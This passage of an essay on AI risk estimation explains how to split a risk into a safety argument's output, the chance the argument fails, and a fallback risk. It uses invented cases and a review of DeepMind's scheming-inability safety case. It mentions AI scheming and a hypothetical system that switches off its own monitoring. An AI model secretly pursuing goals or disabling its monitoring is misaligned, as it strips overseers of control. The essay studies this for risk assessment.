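A government still has to decide what to do in the meantime. If it ignores a 20% estimate because nobody can justify it, it may end up acting as if the risk were close to zero, which nobody can justify either. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that leaving people free is the default and needs no probability to support it. That is a reasonable principle in a liberal state, but like the German court's ruling on the collider, it determines who has to prove their case without establishing how large the danger is.

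One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. If he is right, governments may not need a precise number. Even the skeptics' estimate of 0.12%, applied to eight billion people, gives 9.6 million expected deaths. If that figure were a thousand times too high, the corrected figure would be 9,600, still above the limit of 1,000 that Ord and colleagues used as an illustration for the LHC.

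This reply works well for modest precautions, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, which many people would favor anyway. It works less well for a worldwide halt to AI research. A halt would give up enormous benefits, perhaps including medical advances that would have saved lives, so it might be worthwhile if the risk was 20% but not if it was 0.02%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest here, because the available estimates aren't good enough to tell those two figures apart.

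### Two hundred and forty-one language models

Combining many people's estimates is one way to reduce individual errors. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) tried this with language models, asking 241 of them from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He used the exact wording of an earlier survey that 1,321 AI researchers had answered.

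| | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models were trained on much of the same text, which probably includes published surveys on this question, and 18% of their explanations mention surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that their answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect the training data and the choices developers made in aligning the models. Their close agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had reached their answers independently. The average of those people's answers would deserve some respect, since random individual errors would make it uncertain by only about 0.3 points.

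The number of models is therefore very weak evidence that their estimates are right. Adding more models trained on the same writings doesn't remove a mistake in those writings, just as adding a second safety argument doesn't correct a faulty measurement that both arguments use. If people have published a mistaken argument for a 10% risk many times, 241 models can repeat it and agree as closely as they would if it were correct.

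Two of his findings are harder to explain as simple averaging. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer hardly changed their best estimates, but raised the upper end of their ranges. Perhaps these results reflect the better models' grasp of what AI can do. They may also just reflect greater recall of the literature, or training that made the answers sound more cautious. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, although their estimates differed less from one another.

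Kauk suggests an experiment that could help separate these explanations. Developers could train models without the published estimates and ask them the same question. If those models still answered about 10%, they couldn't simply be repeating a published number, though they might be repeating the arguments behind it, which would still be common in their training text.

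## How to find out whether argument failure divides two estimates

When one person puts a risk at 20% and another at 0.12%, you can't tell from the totals whether they disagree about the world or about how far to trust an argument. They can find out by each writing down the three numbers in the formula, then substituting each other's numbers one at a time to see which one makes their estimates match.

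The exchange shows which of the three numbers is the crux, the one that closes the gap between the two estimates. Nobody can look that number up, so the two people still need a factual question about it that they can investigate.

### Exchanging one number at a time

1. Write the argument down, including the catastrophe, the period and every premise, so that both people are judging the same thing.
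2. Separately, each person writes down a model output, an argument-failure probability and a fallback probability, with a reason for each.
3. Each works out her overall probability and checks that she believes it. If she doesn't, she revises her numbers before seeing the other person's.
4. Each replaces one of her numbers with the other person's, keeps the other two, and recalculates. They do this for all three numbers.
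5. If no single exchange closes most of the gap, they exchange two numbers at once.
6. They look for a factual question that would move whichever number mattered.

The first step, which people often want to skip, is to identify what the two people disagree about. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. If one person counts a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe and the other counts only extinction, their dispute is definitional, and exchanging probabilities won't settle it. Two people who both put the risk at one in 10,000 may still have a moral dispute about whether to accept it.

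They also need a single version of the argument. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes a workshop of 22 experts, points out that comparing results becomes a separate problem when groups model the same AI risk with different structures.

### An invented low-risk case

The developer and the reviewer in this example are fictional, and so are their numbers. The developer has a safety case for a new system, and they both accept that if the safety case is sound, the chance of catastrophe is one in a million.

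| | Model output | Argument-failure probability | Fallback probability | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 2 in a million |
| Reviewer | 1 in a million | 5% | 2% | about 1 in 1,000 |

The developer's sum is

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000002

and the reviewer's is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.001

They agree completely about what the safety case implies, yet their overall estimates differ by a factor of 500. Here is what happens when each adopts the other's numbers:

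| Number adopted from the other person | Developer's estimate becomes | Reviewer's estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Model output | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Argument-failure probability | about 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 48,000 |
| Fallback probability | about 1 in 48,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Both of the last two | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 50 on the argument-failure probability and by a factor of 20 on the fallback probability, so the first disagreement matters a little more. Settling only one of them would still leave the estimates at least 10 times apart.

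How much an exchange seems to matter depends on how the developer and reviewer measure the gap between their estimates. Measured by subtraction, the gap shrinks by 98% if the reviewer adopts the developer's argument-failure probability, but by only 5% if the developer adopts the reviewer's. *CruxBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can pick out useful future information, warns that different measures of a question's usefulness can rank the same questions differently. Ratios are better for tiny risks, because subtraction makes every estimate below one in 10,000 look like zero.

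Suppose the developer responds to the criticism by improving her calculation, and the model output drops from one in a million to one in a billion. The reviewer accepts the new figure, but her overall estimate falls by less than a tenth of one percent. The developer's estimate halves, so the two estimates are now 1,000 times apart instead of 500. The reviewer has accepted everything the new work showed, but the developer may well conclude that nothing could satisfy her.

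### An invented high-risk case

Next, imagine two forecasters who accept that a certain argument about AI, if sound, implies a 40% chance of catastrophe. The concerned forecaster gives the argument a 50% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 0.1% otherwise. The skeptic gives it a 0.2% chance of being sound, with a fallback of 0.04%. Their estimates are

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 0.1% ≈ 20%

0.002 × 40% + 0.998 × 0.04% ≈ 0.12%

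If they exchange fallback probabilities, the concerned forecaster stays at about 20% and the skeptic moves from 0.12% to 0.18%. If they exchange their values for P(A), the chance that the argument is sound, the skeptic moves to 20% and the concerned forecaster to 0.18%. The gap between their estimates therefore comes almost entirely from P(A), and agreeing on the fallback probability would barely narrow it.

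These totals match the medians of the two groups of forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023, but the split into three numbers is invented, and other splits give the same totals. If both forecasters were 90% sure that the argument's structure was sound, but one drew a 22% risk from its premises and the other 0.13%, they would also end up at 20% and 0.12%, but their crux would be the premises. Rosenberg and colleagues give some reason to think that P(A) mattered to the real skeptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to actual demonstrations of dangerous abilities that supported the theory.

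The invented skeptic's 0.2% is a strong claim, since it means that only one argument of this kind in 500 is sound. To get from there to 50%, she would need evidence about 500 times as likely if the argument is sound as if it isn't. But the two forecasters could examine the record of similar arguments. Suppose they agree on a list of 20 past arguments, equally long and equally speculative, and find that two were sound. That result would have a chance of about one in 1,400 at the skeptic's rate and about one in 5,500 at the concerned forecaster's, so both rates look wrong. If they settled on 10%, both would estimate the risk at about 4%.

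They would have to agree on the list before knowing the results, or each would remember the cases that supported her view. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes a similar method, in which scientists who disagree design decisive tests together.

### Getting numbers that people believe

The exchange depends on good estimates. Murray and colleagues collect theirs with a method called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert makes an estimate alone, the group discusses the estimates, each expert can revise hers, and the organizers combine the results. For each number, the organizers ask for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between those two, which helps to reduce overconfidence. Two people looking for a crux should stop before combining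 the results, because an average would hide the gap they want to explain.

Experts sometimes make mistakes in these exercises. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a study of how AI might help attackers, describes one expert who apparently ignored the baseline for a risk factor and gave a number a third as large. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Asking experts to explain each number would probably expose both mistakes.

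Two estimates may differ only because different people made them. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares two panels of cybersecurity experts who judged how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with help from language models of varying ability. The panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, and one was generally lower. If another reviewer on the same side might have written 1% instead of 5%, the gap between the sides could be an accident of who was asked. It would be safer to ask several people on each side, and to trust an explanation of the gap only if the two sides differ more from each other than their own members do.

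People's estimates also drift toward whatever number they see first. For this reason Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, suggest that reviewers judge the remaining risk before they read the developer's view of it. The six reviewers did much of their own work individually before discussing it. They used five grades, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", for how strongly the evidence supported each claim. They published no numbers for this because they thought numbers would be highly subjective, and because the pieces of evidence overlapped.

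Someone with those reservations can still take part by choosing the nearest power of ten. In the low-risk case, the reviewer might say that her failure probability is closest to one in 10 and her fallback closest to one in 100. Those answers are precise enough to show that her disagreement with the developer doesn't come from the model output.

### Evidence that could move each number

Replication mainly lowers the argument-failure probability, and only for mistakes that the second team could catch. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. Rerunning the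 tests would strengthen the support for the first claim but add almost none for the second.

It helps to know how well reviewers catch errors. Murray and colleagues tested one of their expert reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he was due to assess, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. That is encouraging, but a reviewer who catches half of all errors would still catch all three one time in eight. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

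A specific flaw in an argument can change two estimates at once. Google DeepMind had argued that a misaligned AI would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the most capable humans to do severe harm. The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The reviewers had set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion. Knight's loss falls short of that, but the CrowdStrike outage exceeds it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

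Both were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming AI would succeed. But they do cast doubt on a premise, which raises the argument-failure probability. They also show that, if the premise is false, a single bad change could get past ordinary checks and cause harm, which raises the fallback probability.

Removing a named flaw can work just as powerfully in the other direction. Suppose the reviewer in the low-risk case explains her numbers. Of her 5% doubt, 4% is a general suspicion that something may be wrong, and if so she would put the risk at one in 1,000. The other 1% is for a specific possibility, that the system can switch off its own monitoring, and if that is true she thinks catastrophe has a 9.6% chance. Together these give her fallback of 2%:

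(0.04 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.096) ÷ 0.05 = 0.02

The specific flaw accounts for about 96% of the reviewer's overall estimate. If the developer can show that the system has no access to its monitoring, her estimate falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 24,000. Exchanging the two numbers separately would not have revealed that they shared a cause, so each number needs a written reason.

The argument can be tested without a catastrophe by checking its predictions of smaller events, as Ord and colleagues recommend. If the developer's model implies one minor fault per 10,000 uses, there should be about 100 in a million uses, and 400 would give both people a reason to distrust the model. Such tests are difficult for AI misuse. Sources differ widely in how much damage they report, according to Jackson and colleagues. As criminals come to use AI routinely, it will also become harder to know how much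 harm they would have done without it.

A second argument helps if it can still hold when the first fails. Suppose the reviewer and the developer both think the second argument would fail in only one in ten of the cases where the first fails, and their fallbacks stay the same. The reviewer's estimate then falls to about one in 10,000, and the gap between her estimate and the developer's shrinks from a factor of 500 to about 90.

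Changing the fallback probability itself requires evidence about what would stop a catastrophe if the argument were wrong, or about what it would have been reasonable to believe without the argument. A safeguard that relies on none of the argument's premises would count, as would a serious search that finds no route to disaster.

### Where the diagnosis breaks down

The result of the exchange depends on what people count as part of "the argument". Modelers sometimes include a *leak* term, a probability for all the routes to an event that their model leaves out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. If the developer in the low-risk case added a leak of one in 1,000 to her model, its output would rise to about one in 1,000. She would then agree with the reviewer about the total, but nearly all the risk would appear in the model output rather than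 in the doubts about it. The diagnosis therefore applies only to the argument as the two of them wrote it down.

The same problem affects the skeptic in the high-risk case. The concerned forecaster should ask her what she thinks is wrong with the argument. If she says that AI systems won't try to gain power, she is rejecting a premise, and they should include that premise's probability in the model output. If she says that long arguments about the future usually fail, the dispute is about argument failure. Her total might be 0.12% either way, but experiments on AI systems could help resolve the first disagreement and would hardly affect the second.

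A second weakness is that people can invent numbers to fit a conclusion. A reviewer who wants to reach one in 1,000 can multiply 5% by 2%, 1% by 10%, or 10% by 1%. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard record for doubts about a safety case, warns that people can manipulate even numerical measures of confidence to give an illusion of rigor. It recommends writing down the reason for each doubt, the assumptions behind it and its possible effect on the argument, especially when somebody dismisses the doubt.

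One check is to ask the same person about several arguments, including some whose conclusions she likes. A reviewer who gives a safety case a 5% chance of being unsound, but gives an equally long argument for danger only a 0.1% chance, should explain the difference. It may also help to show her the methods before the conclusion.

General doubt is harder to resolve. After the developer refutes the objection about monitoring, the reviewer still has her general 4% doubt, which keeps her estimate about 20 times as high as the developer's. It is reasonable to think that something may be wrong, but that gives the developer no specific claim to refute.

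If the reviewer ties her doubt to a failure rate for comparable arguments, evidence can change it. The developer can dispute the comparison or produce a better record. If she says that no record or test could lower her 4%, the developer should stop sending her new results about the system. The two would do better to discuss whether anyone should run such a system when a doubt of that size can't be removed.

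### What a regulator would gain

Regulators could ask for this because, according to Jackson and colleagues, the EU's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and developers' commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for assessments of systemic risk but leave most of the method open. So far, developers mostly give grades in words. A regulator who required the three numbers separately, with ranges and reasons, could see whether to ask for a better calculation, an independent check or another safeguard. In the low-risk case, the regulator would know not to spend money refining the one-in-a-million estimate.

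A regulator could also check developers' argument-failure probabilities against their record. She can start at once, because people can discover that a report was unsound even when no catastrophe follows. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of one in 1,000 for each of 30 reports, and investigators find a serious flaw in one. The chance of at least one flawed report was about 3% if the developer's rate is right, and about 79% if the true rate is 5%. One flawed report doesn't prove the developer wrong, but it multiplies the odds of the 5% rate against the developer's by about 26.

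Nobody can score the fallback probability this way, so developers would be tempted to hide their optimism in it. A developer could concede a 5% chance that her argument fails, which sounds humble, and then claim a fallback probability of one in 50,000. Her overall estimate would still be about two in a million. The regulator should therefore demand the strongest reasons for whichever number is hardest to check.

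A developer could also define the argument so narrowly that it is almost certainly sound. "The model scored below the threshold on these tests" may be true beyond reasonable doubt, but it leaves out the step from a low score to safety. The regulator can prevent this by requiring the argument to have the safety claim itself as its conclusion. She should also avoid punishing developers for flaws they find and report themselves, or their staff will stop looking for them.

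Opponents of a project can also manipulate the estimate by inflating their doubts. Both kinds of manipulation would be easier to notice if independent reviewers gave their own numbers before seeing either side's. Such reviews take time. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues needed six people for about one day a week over three months. They had little contact with the developer, Google DeepMind, and could not tell whether it had used its safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. The company had listed several possible flaws in its argument and said that the argument would still hold in the near future, but had not estimated the risk that those flaws left or explained why that risk was acceptable. A regulator who required an argument-failure probability and a fallback probability would have had grounds to send the case back.
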